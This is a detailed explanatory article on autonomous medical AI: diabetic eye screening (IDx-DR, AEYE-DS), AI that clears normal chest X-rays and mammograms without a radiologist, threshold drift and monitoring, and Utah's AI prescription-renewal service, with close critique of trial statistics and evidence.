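After the AI test, certified photographers took wide-angle stereo photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the AI's images, and a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the AI's results, and the majority grade became the reference standard. Most doctors would not meet this standard. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. However, the trial didn't test doctors alongside the AI.

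The table shows the 852 patients who had a usable reference reading.

| AI result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| No result | 10 | 23 |

Among patients who got a result, sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity was 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. Their statistical model, which corrected specificity for this, gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

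The trial's goals were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but to succeed it only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did. The paper reports that the system exceeded the 85% goal, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity may be below 85%.

About 4% of patients got no result from the AI. If their clinics referred them all, 183 of the 208 people with disease would reach a specialist, and the other 25 would go home with a negative result. Those 25 make up 1 in 23 negative results, although the rate should be lower in an ordinary clinic, where fewer patients have the disease. Another 40 patients had no complete reference reading. Even if the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

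An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points to the stricter reference standard, the less experienced photographers and the less selected patients. A buyer who relied on the laboratory figure would have expected roughly a quarter as many missed cases as actually occurred.

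### Why the task suited automation

IDx-DR has an unusually clear operating domain. It screens adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using photographs from one model of camera. It gives one result for one disease, and the worst it can do directly is refer someone to a specialist unnecessarily or fail to refer someone who should go.

The AI checks only for retinopathy, while an ophthalmologist looking for it may also notice other diseases. In 11 patients, the trial's expert readers found an enlarged cup (the hollow in the middle of the optic disc), which can be a sign of glaucoma. The AI gave six of these patients a negative result, as it did 13 of 26 patients with signs that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of sight loss. The FDA therefore requires a warning that the test doesn't screen for other diseases.

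The strongest reason to automate was that many patients weren't getting any examination. The comparison in the previous section assumed that a person was available to review each case, which was often not true here. If half of all patients see a doctor who never misses a case, that doctor finds half of the cases. An AI with 87% sensitivity finds as many by examining about 57% of patients, assuming they are as likely to have the disease as the rest. Real doctors miss cases too, so the AI can match them with a smaller advantage in coverage.

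A patient whose case is missed can still lose their sight. The FDA accepted this risk because retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may catch what an earlier one missed. It also expected patients to keep seeing an eye specialist. That second safeguard is weak for the people the system was meant to help, because many of them don't see a specialist every year, and a negative result might persuade some that they needn't go.

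Repeated testing is also less of a safeguard than it sounds. In a separate study, operators tested 24 patients ten times each, and 23 got the same result every time. If each test were independent, the system would miss the same patient twice in a row only about 1.6% of the time, but an early case that it misses today will probably get another negative result tomorrow. A later test is useful because the disease has progressed and become easier to see.

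The trial results support this argument for most patients. Photographs showed vision-threatening disease in 38 patients, and the AI flagged 37 of them. It also flagged all 16 with *proliferative* retinopathy, the advanced form in which abnormal new blood vessels grow. But with only 16 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 17%. The AI also missed three of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. "Low impact" here means that most mistakes can be corrected if the patient comes back in time, not that mistakes are harmless.

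### Who is liable for a missed case

A specialist who misreads a photograph is an obvious person to hold responsible. If an autonomous system misses the disease and the patient loses sight, the patient could blame the clinic that used the system, the company that built it, or possibly a specialist who never saw the patient. Hanhart and colleagues describe the law on this as unresolved.

IDx-DR's maker accepted contractual liability for diagnostic errors. Hanhart and colleagues call this exceptional, since most AI vendors disclaim liability and leave it with the physician. They call such physicians "liability sinks", people held responsible for decisions they have little control over. A family doctor who can't read retinal photographs would be an example.

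The maker's promise makes the party best able to reduce errors pay for them. It also removes one reason for a clinic to have a person check every photograph, which would turn the autopilot back into a copilot. But a contract between a company and a clinic doesn't determine whom an injured patient can sue, and it presumably doesn't cover the clinic's own mistakes, such as using the wrong camera or failing to pass on a referral.

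### Later systems and independent comparisons

Two other systems have since received FDA clearance: EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. AEYE-DS needs one photograph per eye instead of two, and a second clearance in 2024 extended it to a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports the three AEYE-DS trials. Sensitivity was 92% to 93% and specificity was 89% to 94%. More than 99% of patients got a result, and only about one in ten needed drops to dilate their pupils.

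The company's researchers present this as an advance on IDx-DR's 87% sensitivity, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. The published percentages for the first trial imply that the system caught 53 of 57 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 97% that overlaps most of IDx-DR's. The patients also differed, and those in the second trial were a subset of those in the first. The evidence for greater convenience is stronger, since the drops take up to half an hour to work.

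A handheld camera doesn't guarantee a good result. Digital Diagnostics tested its handheld version at eight primary care sites in 2023. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the camera took one image per eye, with less contrast and less coverage of the retina than the desktop model. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, who work on the competing product, cite a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82% for that version. The FDA's practice of tying each authorisation to particular cameras therefore looks sensible.

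Trials run by different companies are hard to compare, so the most useful evidence comes from running several systems on the same patients. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and that most of the algorithms did no better than human graders. One caught only 74% of proliferative cases. The study didn't name the systems, so clinics couldn't use the results to tell which ones to avoid.

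A comparison published in 2025 did name them. It tested eight systems approved for sale in Europe on 201,438 visits to a screening programme in north-east London. Sensitivity ranged from 83.7% to 98.7% for retinopathy serious enough to refer, and from 95.8% to 99.5% for proliferative retinopathy. The programme's first-line human graders caught 96.4% of proliferative cases. The proliferative figures are based on 1,978 visits, far more than the 16 cases in the 2017 trial. The results varied little by ethnicity, age or sex.

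The London systems differed most in their false alarms. Among visits with no visible retinopathy, one system flagged 4.3% and another 61.4%. If England used these systems to screen out normal photographs and sent the rest to human graders, the best system would remove about 77% of visits from the graders' workload, and the worst 26%. Both are approved for diabetic eye screening, so the approval of one product is little evidence of how another would perform or how much work it would save.

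Real clinics also get more unreadable photographs than the trials did. Hanhart and colleagues report rates of 12% to 43% when clinics photograph eyes without widening the pupils. In a Thai screening study, the system rejected 8% to 39% of images, partly because of poor lighting. Patients with unreadable photographs still need an examination, so a clinic that planned for the trial's 4% could have several times as many such referrals as it expected.

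### Whether more patients get examined

A randomised trial in young people with diabetes compared AI screening at the clinic with an ordinary referral to an eye specialist. Retinal Physician reports that everyone in the AI group completed the examination, versus 22% of those referred. The gap is so large because the AI group didn't have to make another appointment. A camera in the clinic, with a specialist reading the photographs later, might have achieved much the same completion rate, but patients wouldn't have had their results that day.

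A trial in Rwanda tested whether patients are more likely to attend a referral appointment if they get their screening result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* describes how researchers screened 827 people and randomly divided the 275 who needed a referral. Some heard the AI's result immediately, while the others waited for a human grader. In the first group, 51.5% went to the appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.048). The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine reports a larger effect in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), where people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up.

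In Rwanda, nearly half of the patients who were immediately told they had tested positive still didn't attend their follow-up appointment, and a more accurate algorithm wouldn't have helped them.

### Why clearance did not bring rapid use

US insurers have had a billing code for AI eye screening since January 2021. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports that by the end of 2023 the code appeared in the records of only 0.09% of almost five million patients with diabetes at 62 healthcare organisations. The yearly screening rate was almost unchanged, at 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023.

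These figures come from billing records and would miss any clinic that used the AI without charging for it. Digital Diagnostics has reported that more than 1,000 clinics use its system, but overall use could still be low if each clinic tests few patients. Over the same two years, the use of remote imaging, in which a clinic takes the photographs and a specialist reads them later, rose by 185%. It also started from a low level, with at most about 7,400 patients in the five years of records, compared with 3,440 for AI. Few clinics seem to have been photographing eyes at all, so distrust of the AI can't be the whole explanation for its low use.

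The researchers who did the count listed cost, lack of awareness, difficulty fitting the system into existing work, and the need for FDA approval of the software for each camera. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues blame the earlier systems' eye drops and slow photography, and argue that only eye specialists can give the drops, but the IDx-DR trial used them in ordinary primary care clinics. A clinic must also find space for the camera, train staff and arrange specialist appointments for everyone who tests positive. The system reads the photographs, but the clinic wasn't doing that work before, and its staff now have to take them.

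Some clinics find this worthwhile. Patients at Tarzana Treatment Centers, a Californian provider, used to take a bus to a specialist and wait a week for results that now take minutes, according to KFF Health News. But in October 2026, AI screening was still more a proposed remedy than a routine service. Bonavitacola (2026) reports in *AAO 2026* that a speaker at the American Academy of Ophthalmology's annual meeting that month used case studies to show how it could reduce inequalities in eye care.

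Countries with national screening programmes already photograph most patients and pay people to grade the pictures. Scotland introduced automated triage in 2011, and Singapore uses an AI called SELENA+ nationally in a semi-automated system. England, which screens about 2.2 million people a year, could save an estimated £8 million to £10 million annually by using AI as the first grader. In the version that researchers evaluated there, people grade every case the AI marks positive and recheck a random 10% of those it marks negative. Those rechecks would give the programme a continuing measure of missed cases, which a US clinic using an autonomous system doesn't automatically get.

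### The missing evidence on patient outcomes

An accurate test helps patients only if its results lead to better health, and very few medical AI systems have been tested on that. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. The search linked 34 devices to registered trials, but only three to trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Accuracy and process measures such as efficiency didn't count as outcomes, so neither the IDx-DR trial nor the trial in young people would qualify.

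The true number may be somewhat higher, because the researchers searched for publications using terms such as "mortality" and "readmission", which could miss a study of eyesight, and found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries. But missing a few dozen trials would barely change the overall result for 1,357 devices.

Part of their criticism applies less to IDx-DR. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. One of the researchers said in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that "Clearance is the beginning of due diligence, not the end." IDx-DR had no existing equivalent, so its maker had to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness. AEYE-DS used the 510(k) route, but with its own trials.

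An accurate test is more likely to help patients in eye screening than in much of medicine, because doctors already know that finding retinopathy early and treating it can save sight. England began national screening in 2003, with people grading the photographs, and by 2009–10 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults. Better diabetes treatment may have contributed. The English programme also invited patients every year, checked its graders and referred people for treatment, whereas an AI in a family doctor's clinic only grades the photographs.

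The studies that Hanhart and colleagues reviewed mainly measured accuracy and efficiency, not whether patients kept their sight. A trial that measured vision loss would need many patients and years of follow-up, because retinopathy progresses slowly. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for autonomous eye screening depends on patients with positive results getting treatment and patients with negative results returning for their next screening.

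## Clearing normal mammograms and chest X-rays without a radiologist

Autonomous eye screening mainly reached people who might otherwise have had no examination. By contrast, radiologists already read most chest X-rays, and in most European breast screening programmes two of them read each mammogram. An AI that takes over some of this reading saves radiologists' time, which hospitals are short of, but it may miss disease that a radiologist would have found.

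Radiologists spend most of their screening time on healthy people. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026). Several companies have therefore built systems that report clearly normal images on their own and leave the rest to radiologists.

### How an AI clears an image

This is selective automation, with a threshold like the one for doubtful invoices. The AI scores each image for how suspicious it looks. It reports images that score below the threshold as normal and passes the rest to radiologists, who sometimes see the AI's marks on the screen.

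The only mistake such a system can make on its own is to clear an image that shows disease. It can't send a healthy person for more tests, because a radiologist reads every image it doesn't clear. Raising the threshold for suspicion clears more images and saves radiologists more work, but also misses more disease.

The same misses can look common or rare depending on what they are divided by. Suppose an AI clears 300 of 1,000 images, and 3 of those 300 show disease, as do 97 of the other 700. The misses are 0.3% of all the images, 1% of the cleared images and 3% of the diseased patients. Only the last figure, which is one minus the sensitivity, shows how well the system protects people who are ill.

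*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of this design. In one of them, an AI in India cleared 99.8% of about a million chest X-rays. Only 0.1% of the cleared images were abnormal, but they made up a third of all the abnormal images in the study.

### Chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a European CE mark in 2022. When it finds no abnormality on a chest X-ray, it issues the report without a radiologist. A CE mark shows that a device meets European safety standards, but The Verge noted that year that the mark requires less evaluation than FDA clearance.

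A Danish study by Plesner and colleagues, included in Vasilev's review, tested a commercial system on chest X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. The AI cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, or 28%. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, so its sensitivity was 99.1%. In total it cleared 130 images, which would have reduced a hospital's reading by only 8.5%, because most of the images were abnormal. The review lists 28% as the share of images the AI sorted by itself, but that figure is the share of normal images it cleared.

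Radiologists miss abnormalities too. Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, report that the original radiologists in the Danish study had caught 93.5% of critical abnormalities. The AI had a lower miss rate partly because it could leave uncertain cases undecided, while the radiologists had to decide every case.

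Schalekamp and colleagues also measured the effect of changing the threshold. They ran another commercial AI on 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, and three chest radiologists classified the findings. The table shows what the AI cleared at a strict threshold and at the vendor's default setting.

| Images the AI cleared | Strict threshold | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 254 | 442 |
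| Finding with no clinical relevance | 45 | 202 |
| Clinically relevant finding | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent finding | 4 | 28 |
| Critical finding | 0 | 0 |
| Total cleared | 314 | 753 |
| Reduction in X-rays to read | 15% | 36% |

At the strict threshold, the AI missed one urgent finding for every 79 images it cleared. The default threshold cleared another 439 images but missed another 24 urgent findings, or one for every 18 additional images. The first images an AI clears are the safest, so each further reduction in workload brings a higher rate of missed findings. The row of zeros shows that the AI missed no critical findings, such as a collapsed lung, but the study had only 19 of them, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 15%.

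One of the four urgent findings missed at the strict threshold was a mass near the root of the lung, which a CT scan confirmed. The vendor designed the software to detect ten abnormalities, and the researchers treated an image as normal if none of the ten scored highly. The software checked for widening of the tissue between the lungs only in the upper chest, which may be why it missed the mass. Software that detects only ten abnormalities can't safely be used to clear an image as normal, because the image may show a different one.

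### The NHS study and its 0.77%

Behold.ai's own staff studied the company's software, red dot, when it was already in use at two hospital trusts in England's National Health Service (NHS). *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) covers 4,654 chest X-rays that family doctors requested over six weeks. The software cleared 930 as normal, but radiologists who checked these found that 36 were abnormal.

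The headline error rate of 0.77% is 36 errors out of all 4,654 X-rays. Among the images the AI cleared, the rate was 3.9%. Nobody rechecked the other 3,724 images for the study, so the total number of abnormal X-rays is unknown and sensitivity can't be calculated. The company also chose the threshold afterwards so that the software would clear exactly 20% of images. In live use, the share it cleared had differed between the two trusts.

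The radiologists considered none of the 36 errors clinically significant. Ten were long-standing bone abnormalities such as old rib fractures, and nine were poor-quality images that the study counted as abnormal. But finding no serious misses in 930 cleared images only puts the rate of serious misses below about 0.3%, by the 3/n rule. If the NHS cleared a fifth of the 7.9 million chest X-rays it took in 2021–22, there could be up to about 5,000 serious misses a year. The true number may be far lower, but a six-week study is too short to show that.

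The software returned a result in seven seconds on average, but a radiologist still checked each cleared image about four hours later. It was therefore a copilot unless a family doctor acted on its result before the check. The Verge reported in 2022 that UK regulators required a radiologist to evaluate all of the product's decisions. The study provides evidence about the AI's errors, but hospitals hadn't yet removed the radiologist.

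The largest study of live use in Vasilev's review covered 575,549 preventive X-rays in Russia. The AI cleared 54.8% of them, and 290 of the cleared images, about 0.1%, were abnormal. The review reports a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false alarms, which would mean that all 260,058 images the AI passed to radiologists were abnormal. That would be 45% of the people screened, but the same review says 1% to 20% is usual. The calculation probably counted every flagged image as abnormal. If 5% of the people really had an abnormality, the sensitivity would be 99.0%, and the AI would have missed ten times the share of them that the published figure implies. Vasilev, who led both the study and the review, concludes with colleagues that such systems are ready for clinical use, but the evidence for that is weaker than the number of X-rays suggests.

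### The Córdoba mammography trial

The best test of clearing mammograms without a radiologist is the AITIC trial, which took place in Córdoba, Spain, between March 2022 and January 2024 and included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71. Some had ordinary digital mammograms, and others had tomosynthesis, which combines several X-ray views into a three-dimensional picture. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

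The trial was *paired*, so the researchers applied both reading strategies to every woman's images. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read the images without AI. In the AI strategy, the commercial system Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. The AI reported examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read those scoring 8 to 10 with the AI's help. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* gives the detailed counts.

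| Result | Standard reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy cut the radiologists' readings by 63.6%. It found 15.2% more cancers but also recalled 14.8% more women. The trial had set a 5% margin for both measures. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in recalls, 9.0% to 20.6%, lies entirely above that margin, so the AI strategy recalled more women than the researchers had said they would accept.

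Allegretto's trade report, *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, says the recall rate achieved noninferiority, but the trial's abstract says it did not. The published percentages imply that the AI strategy recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, so about 190 more healthy women had a worrying call and further tests.

### The cancers in the cleared images

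The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, and the standard readers found cancer in 11 of them, or about one in 1,800. They found no cancer in the other 99.94%, but cancer is so rare that more than 99% would also have been free of it if the AI had cleared the same number at random. Much better evidence that the AI can recognise a normal mammogram is that it let through 11 of the 252 cancers found by either strategy, while random clearing would have let through about 160.

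*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, compares these 11 cancers with 54 that only the AI strategy found. It leaves out 13 others for which the AI passed the images to radiologists, who didn't diagnose the cancer despite having the AI's help. In total, the AI strategy missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, so the fair comparison is 24 against 54, which still favours the AI strategy.

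The gain came from the AI's help with the images that radiologists read, and clearing images without a radiologist reduced it. If two radiologists had also read the cleared images as usual, they would presumably have found the 11 cancers too, for a total of 239. By that estimate, automation missed about 5% of the cancers and saved nearly 40,000 readings. A programme that used the AI's help without the automation would find more cancers but need far more radiologists.

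Nine of the 11 cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, although the AI had cleared fewer of those than of ordinary mammograms. That is about one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. Both counts are small, but they suggest that one threshold may not suit both kinds of image. Judged only by the totals, tomosynthesis looks like the success of the trial, because detection and recalls stayed about level while readings fell by 65.5%.

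Other breast screening studies show the same trade-off. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled two thresholds for replacing the second reader. One saved 44% of the work and missed one cancer that routine reading had found, and the other saved 37% and missed none. Under both, one radiologist still read every mammogram. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a proposal from Norway to send only high-risk examinations to a radiologist. In a reanalysis of 30,724 past examinations, this would have cut reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

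### Cancers that appear later

All these counts omit cancers that nobody found at screening, and an AI may clear images that contain them. Such cancers can later be diagnosed as *interval cancers*, after a clear result and before the next screening. Interval cancers are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

Longer follow-up can greatly lower an AI's measured sensitivity. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past NHS screenings. It caught 91% of the cancers that the NHS had found at screening, but its sensitivity fell to 54% when the researchers added cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months. The first human reader's sensitivity was lower, at 44%, by the same standard. Because longer follow-up can reveal more cancers, the 11 in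 Córdoba are a minimum.

AITIC can't show whether the AI strategy leads to more interval cancers or fewer. Every woman had both kinds of reading, and the doctors followed up what either kind found. The 11 women whose images the AI had cleared got their diagnoses because radiologists read those images anyway. No one can know which of their cancers would have caused symptoms within two years and which would have stayed unnoticed until the next screening.

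A randomised trial can answer that question. The Swedish MASAI trial was randomised, but it tested a different way of using AI. It assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, and HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that 19 were excluded, leaving 105,915. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

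Over two years, the AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women) and the control group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000), according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). The difference of 11 cases could easily be chance in groups of this size, though ecancer describes it as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. An earlier analysis found 44% less reading work with AI. The trial showed that the AI group did not do worse than the control group by more than the agreed margin, which is a strong result for a programme that wants to drop its second reader.

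The study can't by itself justify dropping the first radiologist, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the AI group, including those the AI had rated low-risk, and could recall a woman the AI would have cleared. The interval cancer rate therefore measures the AI and the radiologist together. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, said, "Our study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI."

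The Córdoba figures show why the remaining reader could matter. The 11 cancers in cleared images amount to 0.35 per 1,000 women screened. If all had become interval cancers, an increase of that size would more than cancel the difference of 0.21 between the Swedish groups. Many probably wouldn't have surfaced so soon, and the two programmes differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide to scale. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, also conclude that the evidence supports AI as a second reader and for triage, but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. The review covers work published through 2025, before AITIC.

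### Vara's certification

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a CE certification for what it calls autonomous triage. Its press release, which the investor VI Partners republished as *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), describes the system as the first breast AI certified anywhere to report screening examinations as normal without a radiologist. At least one radiologist must read all remaining examinations. The certificate covers only organised screening, so it does not apply to a woman who has found a lump.

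Vara bases the safety case partly on PRAIM, a study of its software in Germany's screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The software tagged some examinations as normal. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the software rated it very suspicious, a "safety net" alert asked the radiologist to look again. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, and the AI group had slightly fewer recalls.

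PRAIM didn't test autonomous triage, because two radiologists could read every image, including those tagged normal. They also chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and tended to use it for the easier ones. The researchers adjusted for this, but the study wasn't randomised. Stefan Bunk, one of its two lead authors, is Vara's technology chief, and MedTech Dive reports that the company funded the study.

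PRAIM approximated the certified design only by calculation, removing from the AI group's results every recall and cancer that had come from an examination tagged normal. The detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. Detection fell only slightly after the removal because radiologists in the AI group had found just 20 cancers in the 154,891 examinations tagged normal, while the safety net had led to 204 diagnoses. As in Córdoba, the gain came from helping radiologists with suspicious images.

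Attentive radiologists might have found more than those 20 cancers. Radiologists in the control group, who couldn't see the tags, found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the AI would have tagged normal, nearly twice the rate among examinations tagged normal in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance or to differences between the groups, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no confident prediction.

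The same timings give a rough estimate of how long a human check of the cleared images would take. Radiologists took an average of 39 seconds to read an examination tagged normal. At Córdoba's rate of one cancer in about 1,800 cleared examinations, two radiologists would together spend about 39 hours for each cancer they found. At the overall PRAIM rate of one in about 5,800, they would spend 126 hours. In 39 hours they could instead read the mammograms of about 1,400 more women and find roughly nine cancers, if the programme had the machines and staff to screen them. This is the strongest argument for the autonomous mode, but it holds only if a programme is short of radiologists and uses the hours it saves.

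The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* also distinguishes the mode that PRAIM tested from the mode now certified. It adds that Vara hasn't named the body that assessed the product, and that one company document puts Vara's share of German screening at more than 50% while another puts it at more than 60%. It wrongly says that the figure of 461,818 women doesn't appear in the PRAIM paper, where it is the number in the final analysis, after exclusions from the 463,094 screened.

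No screening programme appears to have announced that it uses the autonomous mode. Vara itself wrote that programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow", and any rollout depends on national guidelines. Germany's programme uses two independent readers under a binding guideline, and the NHS also requires two human readers. The next large study in Britain won't test the autonomous mode either. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites in which AI replaces the second reader.

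### When the threshold stops fitting

Vara credits its certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON. According to the company, ATMON sets the threshold for each site and tracks changes in mammography machines, the system's health, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If these signals go outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara presents this as the human oversight that European law will require of high-risk AI, though the return to human reading is automatic.

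Google's work with the NHS shows why such a system is needed. After testing their AI on old mammograms, Kelly and colleagues connected it to 12 London screening sites, run by two screening services, in late 2023 and early 2024. It analysed 9,266 women's examinations without affecting their care. The AI was meant to be a second reader, not to clear images alone, but it also depended on a threshold that the researchers had set using historical data.

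After about two weeks, the AI was recalling far more women than the researchers had intended. They reset the thresholds and continued.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. With the new threshold, it was within that limit at the first service but still 5.3 points above the first reader's at the second.

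The AI could still rank suspicious images above normal ones as well as it had in the earlier test, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold was no longer in the right place. The historical mammograms dated from about 2016. Since then, some sites had bought a newer model of machine, and in the older data the AI had already recalled 10.9% of women imaged on that model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of women had changed.

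This drift was easy to see because it produced too many alarms. In a system that clears images, the same shift would send extra work to radiologists, who would complain. A shift in the other direction would be far more dangerous. If a new machine made every image look a little less suspicious, the AI would clear more of them, including some with cancer, and the first visible effect would be a welcome fall in workload.

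### What monitoring can detect, and what happens next

Within days, a monitoring system can detect a sudden change in the share of images the AI clears, but it takes much longer to tell whether the AI is missing cancers. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month and found about 12 cancers. If its detection rate fell by a fifth, it would find two or three fewer a month. That is well within ordinary variation, so the fall would take about a year to become clear. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week, and their whole silent deployment included only 73 cancers.

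Having radiologists recheck a random sample, as researchers did in England's eye screening, helps less here because cancer is much rarer. A site that rechecked a tenth of its cleared mammograms would examine about 110 a month. At the overall PRAIM rate, it would find one missed cancer in about four years. Pooling results from a whole country would provide enough data much sooner, but could hide a fault at one site. Interval cancers are a better measure of harm, but they take months or years to appear.

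ATMON therefore has to rely more on early signs, such as a new machine or a change in the scores, than on missed cancers. That is reasonable, since the Google study found its problem the same way, using the recall rate because the outcomes weren't yet known. But Vara hasn't announced what limits trigger a return to human reading, how often ATMON has triggered one, or how many examinations a site would clear before it did. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge how much harm the system would prevent.

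Returning to human reading also requires enough radiologists. In Córdoba, going back from the AI strategy to standard reading would have raised readings from 22,768 to 62,602, nearly three times as many. A programme that had cut staff to match the lighter workload couldn't absorb that, and women would wait longer for their results. Several sites with the same new machine might also revert at the same time, leaving them unable to lend each other radiologists.

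The radiologists who remained might also recall too many healthy women at first, because they would have become less familiar with ordinary cases. Under the AI strategy in Córdoba, radiologists recalled about one in seven of the women whose mammograms they read, compared with about one in 21 under standard reading. A programme could limit the problem by having its radiologists keep reading some ordinary mammograms, but it would then save less time.

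## Renewing prescriptions by AI in Utah

Doctronic, an AI service in Utah, judges whether a patient should keep taking a medicine, relying mostly on what the patient tells it. AI that screens eyes or mammograms, by contrast, judges an image and reports a result.

In the United States, a prescription for a long-term medicine eventually runs out of refills, and the pharmacy normally can't supply more until a doctor or another licensed prescriber renews it. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to get some renewals through Doctronic's AI system for $4. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes the system as renewing prescriptions "autonomously". Utah had authorised it to work without human review, but for at least the first seven months a doctor reviewed every renewal before it went to the pharmacy.

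### One renewal, step by step

The procedure comes from the state's contract with the company, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026). All the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025, although its title still includes the word "draft".

Suppose a woman is about to run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She opens an account on Doctronic's website, and an outside service verifies her identity. She photographs the label on her pill bottle. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, it displays a message that it is unable to help, with an address for technical support.

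Next, the system checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. If her doctor has changed the dose since she got the bottle, the newer prescription should appear there, and the system passes her case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

A chatbot then asks why and how she takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses and her other medicines, and whether she has had the blood tests her treatment requires. The system looks for harmful interactions, compares her answers with clinical guidelines, and approves the renewal or escalates it. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI, can also refer it to one of the company's doctors.

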